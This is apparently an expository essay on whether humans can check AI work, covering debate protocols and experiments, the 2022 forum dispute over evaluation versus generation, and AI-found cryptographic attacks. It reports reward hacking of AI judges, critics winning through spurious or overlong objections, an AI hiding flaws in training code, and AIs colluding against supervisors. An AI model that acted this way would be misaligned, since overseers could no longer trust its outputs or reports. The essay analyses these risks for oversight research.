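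In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as an answer to obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. Alice can challenge any probability she thinks is wrong, but she can't expect to gain by this if she doesn't know where the error is either. Suppose her argument depends on 1,000 steps all being right, and Bob gives each one a probability of 99.9%. If errors in the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right, so the judge should not accept it.

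An honest argument of 1,000 steps could fail for the same reason. The theorem therefore assumes that true answers have stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. An argument from several independent lines of evidence can be stable, but a long chain of deductions usually is not. If the argument is stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent. Guan and Hou made the first full trial of the protocol in *When Debate Fails*, training language models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They reported misaligned incentives despite designing the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions.

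### Experiments with people and weaker AIs as judges

Most early experiments used questions about long stories. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters quote from a story that the judges could not read in full. The judges answered correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a "consultancy", in which one person argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

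Some of these gains probably came from the quotations. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, and judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question without one. Those debaters had not been trained for the task. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen and colleagues, then gave the first evidence that training AIs to win debates could make judges more accurate.

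The largest recent experiment with people gives debate modest support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several versions of the task. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, so guessing would score 50%. In the basic version, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Because the debate group started 10 points lower, it finished only 8.8 points ahead.

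Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of small groups of judges and gave more weight to the confident ones. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but it did not consistently help weaker AI models. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. Weaker AI judges assessed a stronger AI's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, in some runs with a critic added. The critic improved the judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones,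 and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a critic helps only judges who can and do check its claims.

Training is a harder test of the judge, because it rewards whatever the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors.) Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded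 it for matching the known answers.

Extra rounds of argument seem to matter more under this kind of pressure. Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters had no such training, found that rebuttals added nothing to a single critique. But Kenton and colleagues found that another round could make up for a weaker judge, and Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found that longer debates were harder to win by exploiting the judge.

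Critics can exploit the judge too. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real errors. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, likewise found that debate training produced more accurate answers but also critics that won by raising spurious objections. Both teams could tell when the judge was fooled because they knew the right answers to the mathematics problems. Developers would not have that warning if they used debate for questions that nobody could otherwise check.

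## The counting argument of April 2022: how much selection a reviewer leaves undone

In April 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed using AI to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody has a list of right answers for this work. In *Alignment MVP*, Leike suggests that fully solving alignment may not be among the small set of problems that humans can solve. Developers should therefore aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned well enough to help find better solutions. People would still review its proposals, and in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in alignment research, as in many other fields.

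In a thread on the forum LessWrong titled *A minimal viable product for alignment*, John Wentworth objected that if developers select proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also select for proposals that fool the reviewer. Another commenter quantified the gap between looking promising and being right.

### A hundred bits short

The commenter considers every string of 10,000 binary digits, enough for about 200 words of plain text, and guesses how many meet each of three requirements. Halving a set of possibilities takes one bit of selection, so cutting 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings down to 2²⁰⁰ takes 800 bits.

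| Strings | Number | Bits of selection from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All strings | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | |
| Coherent English | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 9,000 |
| Alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer | 2²⁰⁰ | 800 |
| Promising proposals that are also correct | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |

The reviewer's approval supplies 9,800 of the 9,900 bits needed to reach a correct proposal, or about 99%. But an AI that picks at random from the promising proposals has only a 2¹⁰⁰/2²⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, chance of picking a correct one, which is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

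The commenter concludes that such an AI is not aligned enough for Leike's plan. It needs another 100 bits of selection towards truth, and further selection for appearance can't supply them, because all 2²⁰⁰ proposals already look promising. But the commenter finds it plausible that the bits could come from somewhere else, and gives the example of truth-seeking human researchers, who reach only a tiny part of the 2²⁰⁰ promising proposals, most of it correct.

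The 100 missing bits are unchecked bits. If a checker would accept *A* outputs, and *G* of those are good, then

unchecked bits = log₂(*A*/*G*)

Suppose a reviewer would accept 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are good. An AI that picks one of them uniformly at random produces a good output 1% of the time, and the review leaves log₂ 100, or about 6.6, unchecked bits. If the reviewer adds a test that rejects 900 of the 990 bad outputs and none of the good ones, the chance of a good output rises to 10% and the unchecked bits fall to about 3.3. If the test rejects all 990 bad outputs, no unchecked bits remain.

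A check that is both sound and complete accepts exactly the good outputs, so *A* equals *G* and the number of unchecked bits is log₂ 1, or 0. This is true however new the output is. The prime factors of a large number may be entirely new to a user, but multiplying them leaves no unchecked bits.

Soundness alone brings the number to zero. An incomplete check only wastes good outputs, so if it accepts one good output in ten, the AI has to produce ten times as many. Leike said in the discussion that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than catching every good one, because extra computing can make up for the good ones lost. He thought that if people could review alignment proposals without accepting any bad ones, training an AI on their ratings should in principle be enough. He considered this unlikely, though he did not rule it out for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

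### More requirements and longer reviews

Wentworth gave a more general version of the argument. He compared the number of possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals with the number that also are good. The second group has to meet one more requirement, and his heuristic is that when documents can differ in very many ways, any requirement that isn't simple makes the set exponentially smaller. He argued that tricking a reviewer is, in this sense, much easier than writing a good proposal.

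For example, suppose a proposal involves 20 design choices, each with two options, only one of which works. If the reviewer can't tell which, 2²⁰ versions look equally good but only one is, which leaves 20 bits unchecked. If the reviewer learns to judge ten of the choices, 1,024 versions still pass.

The set shrinks this fast only if passing the review gives no information about the other choices. A requirement that follows from what the reviewer has already confirmed removes no documents. Help could matter a great deal if it let the reviewer confirm something that settled many of the choices at once, as a formal proof can, though Wentworth thought it made little difference to his argument whether the reviewer had help.

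Somebody asked the first commenter whether the 2²⁰⁰ promising proposals would survive a week's study by a top researcher such as Paul Christiano, or only a quick look during training. The commenter replied with rough guesses for different lengths of review, assuming that people can always find the truth eventually. With 2¹⁰⁰ correct proposals, they work out as follows:

| Review | Proposals accepted | Unchecked bits | Chance that an even draw is correct |
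| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During training | 2³⁰⁰ | 200 | about 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| Christiano for a day | 2²⁵⁰ | 150 | about 1 in 10⁴⁵ |
| Christiano for a month | 2²⁰⁰ | 100 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Christiano for five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

By these figures, a review must last 30 to 60 times as long to remove 50 more bits. If that ratio held, removing the last 50 would take a review of 150 to 300 years. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence for the figures, which only illustrate that a review can get much better and still leave a large gap.

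Christiano expected longer reviews to help more than this. He agreed that fooling people is easier than doing good work if they look only briefly. But in long reviews where well-informed critics point out holes, he thought doing good work quickly becomes easier, although this depends on the kind of work. His view is compatible with the table because the commenter compared how many good and bad proposals would pass, whereas Christiano compared how hard it is to produce one of each.

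### Human authors

Christiano also replied that the counting argument applies just as well to people. If it were decisive, almost everything people wrote in order to look like good alignment research would be persuasive but bad. He thought this was "kind of true and kind of not true".

Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own reasoning, so they can trust the process that led to a proposal as well as the proposal itself. They can give readers some of the same assurance by explaining their thinking clearly, because it is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI's thinking is probably very different from ours, so Wentworth expected that faking reasoning people can follow might be easier for an AI than actually reasoning that way.

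Another commenter added that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but probably weren't selected for looking secure while being insecure. Reviewers already rely on human authors' good faith, even when they can't tell a safe proposal from an unsafe one.

These answers explain why the count doesn't rule out good research by people, whose proposals are not a random sample of whatever would get past a reviewer. The count leaves this fact out, so it can't settle the matter for an AI either, unless there is reason to think the AI's proposals are such a sample.

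### The assumption of an even draw

The conclusion that the AI will almost certainly fail depends on the assumption that it draws evenly from the outputs that pass. Suppose instead that it is *w* times as likely to offer any particular good output as any particular bad one that would pass. The chance that an accepted output is good is then

*wG* / (*wG* + *A* − *G*)

In the example with 1,000 accepted outputs and 10 good ones, an even draw (*w* = 1) gives a 1% chance of a good output. If *w* is 99, the chance is 50%. If *w* is 1/99, as it might be for an AI that was trying to mislead its user, the chance is about 0.01%. With the commenter's original figures, *w* has to be about 2¹⁰⁰ for the chance to reach 50%, which is the 100 bits of selection towards truth that the commenter asked for.

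Ordinary programmers can achieve a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Suppose a user wants a program that says whether each whole number from 1 to 1,000 is prime, and tests it on 900 of them. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer for the remaining 100 numbers, and only one is right in every case, so the test leaves 100 bits unchecked. Picking one of these ways uniformly at random would almost certainly fail. But a programmer uses the same few lines of code to produce all 1,000 answers, and if they are right for 900 numbers, they are very probably right for the rest. A dishonest programmer who knew which numbers the user would test could just as easily write a program that passes the test and gets all the other answers wrong.

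Christiano suggested estimating the danger by imagining that people had delegated the work to sociopathic humans, or to humans with slightly different strengths. This is better than counting because the estimate then depends on what an author would try to do and how hard it would be. It can also give a higher estimate of the danger than counting does, since a skilled and dishonest author might produce something worse than a uniform random draw would.

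The uneven draw also helps with the dispute over whether the reviewer's intelligence matters. Christiano said that the counting argument's conclusion did not depend on how smart the reviewer was, and that this mostly proved the argument was "untethered from the key considerations". Wentworth replied that the reviewer's intelligence was not a key consideration. Christiano said it seemed obviously wrong that being better at evaluation should make no difference until the evaluator was almost perfect, and Wentworth agreed that this sounded like a crux.

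With an even draw, Wentworth is right for practical purposes. A reviewer who leaves 50 bits unchecked is vastly better than one who leaves 100, but both will almost certainly accept a wrong proposal. If *w* is 2⁶⁰, however, the first reviewer accepts about 1,000 correct proposals for every wrong one, while the second accepts about a trillion wrong proposals for every correct one. So when the AI's proposals lean towards truth, but too weakly to be relied on without review, whether an accepted proposal is likely to be correct can depend entirely on how much the reviewer checks.

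An excellent check can also leave millions of bits unchecked. Freivalds' test, for example, can check a claimed product of two 1000 × 1000 matrices using 20 random columns, with all numbers reduced to their remainders on division by 101. The 20 columns fix at most 20 combinations of the 1,000 numbers in each row of the claimed product, so at least 980 numbers per row remain free. At least 101⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ matrices would therefore pass, and only one is correct, which leaves at least 6.5 million bits unchecked. Yet any particular false product has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and whoever supplies the product can't know in advance which false ones would pass.

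A human reviewer's blind spots change much less from one review to the next, and an AI trained on the reviewer's ratings can learn to exploit them even if nobody intends it to. Training on an AI judge's ratings can have the same effect, as it did for the Gemini model that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained without a critic.

### Where the missing selection could come from

Several people in the discussion thought that a different kind of training could avoid the problem. One commenter argued that it arises only if developers reward an AI for research that people rate highly. The commenter said an AI that imitates existing alignment research would be no more likely to fool reviewers than that research is, and could still speed up the field. Another comment in *A minimal viable product for alignment* similarly argued that training a model only to predict the next word of a text doesn't reward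 it for impressing a reviewer. This second commenter acknowledged that training a model on its own outputs could create such a reward, and suggested including experimental results to keep the new data tied to reality.

Imitating human authors would probably give the AI much of the selection they have. But imitation offers no clear reason to expect better proposals than people already make, and Leike wanted the AI's help partly because people might be unable to solve the problem. Developers also train the leading models of 2026 with rewards, so those models do not purely imitate people.

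Developers could instead supervise how the AI reaches its proposals. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Leike describes Christiano as favouring the second approach in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, a collection of Leike's forum comments. In Leike's description, people could trust an output much more if they had closely guided the AI through every step of producing it. Leike expected this to make the AI somewhat less competitive and thought it might take far more of people's time. He thought being less competitive need not matter much for alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market.

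*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes "training for truth-seeking", in which developers would train AI agents to improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers do, and to report their findings about as faithfully as top human experts. If this worked, it would directly do the selection that a reviewer leaves undone. But developers would need some way to recognise truth-seeking during training, or they might reward agents that only appeared to seek the truth.

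An AI's errors can also get past reviewers when the AI isn't trying to deceive them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect research by AI agents to contain undetected systematic errors even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. The resulting safety assessments could be convincing but catastrophically misleading, and could lead developers to release a misaligned AI by mistake.

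## The 2022 dispute over whether evaluation is easier than generation

Later in 2022, the disagreement between Wentworth and Christiano grew into a wider dispute about whether judging good work is easier than producing it. Yudkowsky and Leike joined in, and the participants disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind.

### Plans that depend on facts people lack

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that a highly capable AI would kill everyone. Several items concern what he calls a pivotal act, a use of AI that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

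In points 28 to 30 he argues that people could not check a plan for a pivotal act before carrying it out:

1. An AI that is smarter than people considers options they never think of, so they can't go through all the possibilities themselves.
2. The plan takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell from reading it whether the consequences will be good.
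3. If people could carry out a pivotal act now, they would not need the AI. The plan must therefore use facts they lack, including at least the fact that these actions lead to the result they want.
4. So people can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.

Point 36, which contains the example of a thirteenth-century air conditioner, makes a similar argument about human minds. Yudkowsky allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe. But people understand their own minds poorly, so he expects such an AI to defeat them in that domain with a strategy they would not understand even if they saw it.

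This claim is narrower than the argument that every valuable output contains something its user can't check. It concerns plans that change the world, where people have to know all the effects before anyone acts. Yudkowsky says most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

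Knowing all the effects is also a very high standard. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could meet it for the plans of an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. Nobody meets it for a new medicine either, but people test medicines in stages and stop when something goes wrong.

The step from the third point to the fourth assumes the missing facts stay missing. An AI could supply them along with evidence, and one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows how this might work. He says people lack a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work. He compares these ideas to the ReLU, a function inside neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. For decades, most networks used a more complicated function that worked much worse. Researchers took a long time to find the ReLU and show its value, but anyone told about it could have trained a small network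 with each function and compared the results.

Yudkowsky worries that ideas for controlling an AI may not be testable this way. Some problems may appear only once a system is capable enough to be dangerous, so a method could pass every test that is safe to run and then fail.

### Christiano's examples and the objections to them

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replied that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is far easier than generating it. He thought Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. But he also disliked the concept of a pivotal act, and he used contributions to alignment research as his example of what people would check. Researchers can study such a contribution for months, run its code and ask for more evidence before anyone relies on it. They might therefore be able to check it even if nobody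 could foresee everything a world-changing plan would do.

When somebody asked for examples from different fields, Christiano gave several from areas where he had worked or that he knew something about:

| Work | Why he thought checking was easier |
| --- | --- |
| A paper in theoretical computer science | Even a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea that they could not have come up with |
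| A machine learning paper | The same holds, but the checker usually needs more than the paper, such as its code or an independent replication |
| A program | The checker can use it, get clear explanations and ask for good tests |
| A theory in physics | The checker can see how well it explains known phenomena |
| A computer chip or a quantum computer | The checker can run experiments on it |

He believed the same about philosophy papers, work on the future and alignment ideas, particularly if authors had to justify them convincingly. He acknowledged that there was less objective evidence in these areas.

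In most of these examples, the checker can get evidence beyond the output itself by running the program or the chip, comparing the theory with observations, or asking the author for an explanation. So the examples mainly support the claim that checking is easier when the author cooperates or the checker can experiment.

One commenter agreed that checking is much easier than generation but doubted that it is easy enough. If checking always takes 1% as long as doing the work, people could check 1,000 hours of work in 10 hours, but if an AI produced something that would have taken them a million years, checking it would take 10,000 years. Another commenter thought the outcome might therefore depend on how fast AI improves. People would need to get help from weaker systems while the plans were still simple enough to check.

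A further objection was that much of an expert's skill lies in knowing what to look for. Somebody who isn't a hacker can't easily tell who the good hackers are. Christiano's side answered that a non-expert can still see whether a particular hack works. But a good hacker also cares whether other people can understand the code and change it later, and a non-expert may not think to ask about that. The objection applies only when users don't know everything they want from the output, but in those cases it is serious.

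Even experts can miss a subtle error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that it was wrong. The example supports both sides of the dispute, because the flaw took eleven years to find, but Heawood could demonstrate it with a single map on which Kempe's method failed.

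Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Several commenters argued that examples of honest work are weak evidence about how hard it is to check the work of a deceptive author. With enough deception, checking what someone says could be harder than finding out the truth without them.

Christiano replied that someone who wants only to make a chip that people will consider useful will usually end up making a useful one. He thought it was apparently much harder to deliberately make a chip that people consider useful when it isn't, and that recognising a good argument against such a chip would be much easier than designing it.

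This is plausible for chips, since buyers run them on demanding tasks and notice if they fail. It's less plausible for things buyers can't test, such as advice about events twenty years away, where good and bad advice may look alike for most of that time.

### Leike's figures from peer review

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) draws its examples from a wider range of activities. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and Leike argues that if they learned nothing from this, promotions and dismissals would be essentially random.

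He also discusses cases where checking is hard. Without expensive laboratory equipment, buyers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what the label claims, and low-quality products often flood such markets. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very difficult.

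The encrypted picture of a dog is hard to recognise only because the checker sees nothing but the encrypted data. If the person who encrypted the picture also supplies the key, the checker can decrypt the data and look. The key is a certificate, although someone who wants to keep the picture secret won't provide it.

Leike's most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had some papers reviewed by two separate committees. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, which Leike calls an incredibly high rate given how little time the reviews took.

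Some of that agreement would occur by chance, however. Suppose two committees each accept a proportion *p* of the papers and their decisions have nothing to do with each other. Both accept a paper with probability *p*², and both reject it with probability (1 − *p*)², so

agreement by chance = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Leike doesn't give the acceptance rate, but NeurIPS usually accepts about a quarter of submissions. With *p* = 0.25, chance agreement is 0.0625 + 0.5625, or 62.5%. For every 100 papers, the two cases compare as follows:

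| Decision | Unrelated committees | Committees that agree 77% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept | 6.25 | 13.5 |
| Both reject | 56.25 | 63.5 |
| They disagree | 37.5 | 23 |

The committees' agreement was therefore about 39% of the way from chance to perfect. A paper that one committee accepted had a 54% chance of being accepted by the other, which is much better than the 25% expected by chance but still close to a coin toss. If the acceptance rate were 20%, chance agreement would be 68%, and the 54% would fall to about 43%.

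Leike also reports 94% agreement on accepting papers rated for a talk or "spotlight". If the second committee accepted 94% of the papers that the first rated that highly, this is strong evidence that reviewers recognise the best work. But if the 94% measures how often the committees agreed on whether a paper deserved the rating, it might be little better than chance. If each committee gave the rating to only 4% of papers, chosen at random, they would still agree on about 92% of papers, mostly ones that neither chose.

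So twelve hours of review provides only a little information about a paper that took 1,000 hours to write. Two committees could also agree because they share a mistaken view. Much of the authors' time goes into experiments that reviewers don't repeat, so reviewers rely on the authors to report their results honestly. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether those papers advance science.

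Leike says his examples point heavily toward alignment research being easier to evaluate than to produce, but he doesn't claim they prove it. His main caveat is about outputs designed to deceive. A malicious AI could hide a flaw in training code by controlling only the source of random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If the code might be dangerous to run, reviewers can't test it by running it. In this case, he says, people might find it easier to rewrite the code themselves than to find a hidden flaw.

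### A program that halts

Wentworth replied to the general principle that month with a counterexample. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* compares writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, with deciding whether a given program halts. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but deciding whether a given program halts is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Wentworth left readers to argue about what this means for alignment.

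One reader compared the example to asking someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to make a twelve-inch pile, but checking that a pile is over six inches can require very precise instruments if it is 6.0000001 inches tall. The person who asked for the pile can instead say, "could you make it taller?" Similarly, suppose a user asks for a program that halts and gets one that looks for a contradiction in standard arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The user can ask for another program without having to settle whether arithmetic is consistent.

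Others said that the author should have to prove that the program halts, and that the user should send back any proof that is too hard to check. A cruder rule is to accept only programs that have no loops and never call themselves, since such programs always halt. Similarly, some websites let users write in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but not in ordinary web code, because it's easier to check that Markdown is harmless.

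Another commenter observed that checking a yes-or-no answer never has to be harder than finding it, since the verifier can find the answer independently and compare the two. This doesn't work for Wentworth's first task because many programs halt, so a user who writes one learns nothing about whether the program they received also halts.

The halting example therefore refutes the claim that checking is always easier, but it doesn't show that users have to accept programs they can't check.

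A defender of the example replied that it matters for what it suggests about adversaries. The check must work for any program someone might submit, and an adversary will look for one that fools both the check and the user. The defender also thought everyday experience misleads because people tend to hand over tasks whose results are easy to check. Reviewing papers, for instance, seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to find every problem. Almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence.

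The person who had made the sand comparison answered that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. They argued that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Whether that is enough depends on how often the fraud can be repeated. An employer with a 30% chance of catching each of a clerk's frauds has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten, and can then dismiss the clerk. But a 30% chance of catching an attempt is poor protection if a single success would be catastrophic, the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

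### Finding flaws and ruling them out

The same commenter agreed that it can be extremely hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, since a defender has to check everywhere an attacker could have hidden one. But once somebody points out a real flaw, it is usually easy to confirm, so people could use one AI to find flaws in another's work. As evidence, the commenter cited a contest for C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave. Laypeople could recognise the trick in some entries fairly quickly once someone had explained it. If a user can't follow an explanation, the AI can show that the flaw is real by carrying out the attack.

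The defender objected that people would rarely notice cases where even a correct explanation fails to convince them, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter replied that people could look for flaws that take 1, 10 or 100 hours to understand, in areas such as software where a successful attack eventually proves that the flaw is real.

Someone else then asked how finding flaws could ever show that none remain. An AI points out a problem, people fix it, and the AI points out another. Eventually the AI stops finding problems, and people have to decide whether to believe the work is safe.

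The commenter who favoured using AI critics had already left the discussion and didn't answer, but a partial answer is possible. A critic's failure to find a flaw is evidence if the critic would probably have found one. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a program has a serious flaw, and a critic finds and reports such flaws 90% of the time. If the critic reports nothing, the chance falls to

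(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If an output has a 50% chance of being flawed and a critic reports no flaws, that chance falls to about 1% if the critic would find and report 99% of flaws, but stays at 50% if it would withhold any flaws it found. Unlike a reported flaw, the critic's silence is useful evidence only to the extent that the critic can find flaws and is willing to report them.

Developers can plant flaws to estimate how often a critic succeeds. Leike describes a similar test of human evaluators, in which researchers deliberately improve or worsen some of a model's answers and see whether people notice. However, a clever adversary may hide its flaws better than the researchers do, and a critic might detect that the planted flaws are a test.

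Yudkowsky expected very capable AIs to cooperate against the people supervising them. In point 35 of his list, one AI checks another's design for a tiny machine. The two have different goals, but the designer commits to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the design. A person would see only that the checker had approved it.

Christiano expected supervising AIs to keep pace with the systems they check. In a written discussion that December, Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture asked why a supervising AI trained on safe plans would be good at judging dangerous ones. Christiano proposed making the planner and the supervisor two parts of one model, trained on the same data. He asked Alfour what would let the planner, but not the supervisor, cope with new situations. He acknowledged that the proposal could fail if the supervisor didn't use everything the planner understood,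 an instance of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Learning to recognise a good cipher

Checking may be quick only because people have already spent years learning how to do it. This had come up in April, in the same discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* as the counting argument. One commenter had argued that if people couldn't recognise good alignment proposals, nobody who found one could convince others to use it. Another replied that people are more likely to be convinced too easily, and pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography, where arguments that looked good often contained hidden flaws.

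A defender of easy evaluation said there was basically no question that recognising a good cryptographic system is easier than inventing one. The critic responded with the example of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Before designing it, cryptographers had to discover the kinds of attack that a cipher must withstand. The critic guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps 10% as much time as acquiring the knowledge. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, so people still don't fully know how to recognise a good cipher. The critic thought that if they did, finding one would be trivial compared with the work they had already done.

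The comparison depends on how many outputs people want to check. If designing a cipher takes one year and learning to judge ciphers takes ten, then judging a single cipher takes ten times as long as designing it. If people judge a hundred, the learning averages a tenth of a year per cipher. The defender's claim is about judging one more cipher after learning how, whereas the critic included the learning.

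In alignment research, people may still have much of that learning to do. The critic thought that cryptography was easier than alignment and that philosophy was a better comparison. An AI could help people learn what to look for, but they would then have to judge whether its lessons were right. Some lessons would be easy to check, since people can test whether a new kind of attack works. It is much harder to confirm that a list includes every important kind of attack.

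### The dispute since 2022

In 2024 Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to one belief. As he understood it, Christiano thought that people can generally check solutions easily, so it makes sense to delegate work to an AI. Wentworth thought that people often don't know what they want or what to pay attention to, and that even ordinary products like refrigerators have faults their buyers overlook. He expected alignment work by AIs to have similar faults.

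Critics answered that Christiano had claimed checking is *easier* than generation, not that it is easy, so an overlooked fault would count against his claim only if building a better product were easier than noticing the fault. Wentworth replied that he wasn't claiming most important properties are hard to check. He thought people couldn't safely delegate an AI system's alignment if their survival depended on the system having even one property they couldn't check.

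That is a much narrower claim than the title of Wentworth's 2022 post suggests. It depends on whether such a property exists and whether people could establish it in some other way, so counting examples of easy and hard checking can't settle it. Wentworth still saw a significant chance that people would successfully hand over most alignment work, although he didn't expect it to go well in most cases.

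In 2025, Carlsmith proposed separating alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and suggests using a lot of that research to help automate the rest safely. People can evaluate the rest, which he calls conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include a new argument about how AI might become dangerous and an overall case that a system is safe to release.

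Research can move from one category to the other. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions that astronomers could test. In a talk at Anthropic that April, Carlsmith noted that alignment researchers have some advantages over other scientists, since they can repeat experiments quickly and read or change any part of the model they study. He was less confident about conceptual work, because people have a poor record of reaching agreement by argument alone in fields such as philosophy and politics.

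A reader of Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong worried that this difference would favour work on making AI more capable. Developers can ultimately measure that work by fairly objective results such as revenue, and they can try again after failures. Alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty, and a failure could be permanent. AI might therefore speed up the more dangerous kind of research first, even if people could eventually check both.

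In 2025, Yudkowsky raised the related problem of how developers who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could come to have good reason to trust an AI's arguments. Suppose a funder holds a contest for essays about its own mistakes, and its judges always give the prize to an essay saying that AI is even less risky than the funder thinks. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to write reassuring essays.

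He received the reply that developers could train AI agents mostly on tasks with known answers, then train them for truth-seeking. A critic asked why good performance on tasks that are easy to check should carry over to tasks that aren't. If it does, people can check the agents where checking is easy and rely on them elsewhere. They would still be trusting the agents, but on the basis of tested performance.

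By July 2026, AIs were producing new attacks on cryptographic systems. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) discusses two of them. One was a full attack on a weaker version of the digital signature scheme HAWK, and it ran in a few hours. Anyone could check it by running the code and seeing whether it recovered keys and signed messages of their choice. The other, a faster attack related to AES, was "not so easy" to check.

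A language model found the AES attack without human help. The attack would take at least 2⁸⁹ steps, or almost 20 billion years on a computer performing a billion steps a second, so nobody can confirm it by running it in full. The researchers used other computations to gain confidence in the result. Both outputs were claims that an attack exists, but only the other attack was short enough to demonstrate.

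*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* also argues, from a practitioner's perspective, that even when models are good at producing real results, they are much better at producing misleading ones that look real, so human attention is often more necessary than before.

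## Whether cheap checking carries over to tasks without an exact statement, 2022 to 2026

Anyone could check the attack on HAWK because cryptographers have an exact definition of a forged signature. People rarely have such a definition of what they want, and the theorems about certificates and interactive proofs all assume one.

### Choosing a refrigerator

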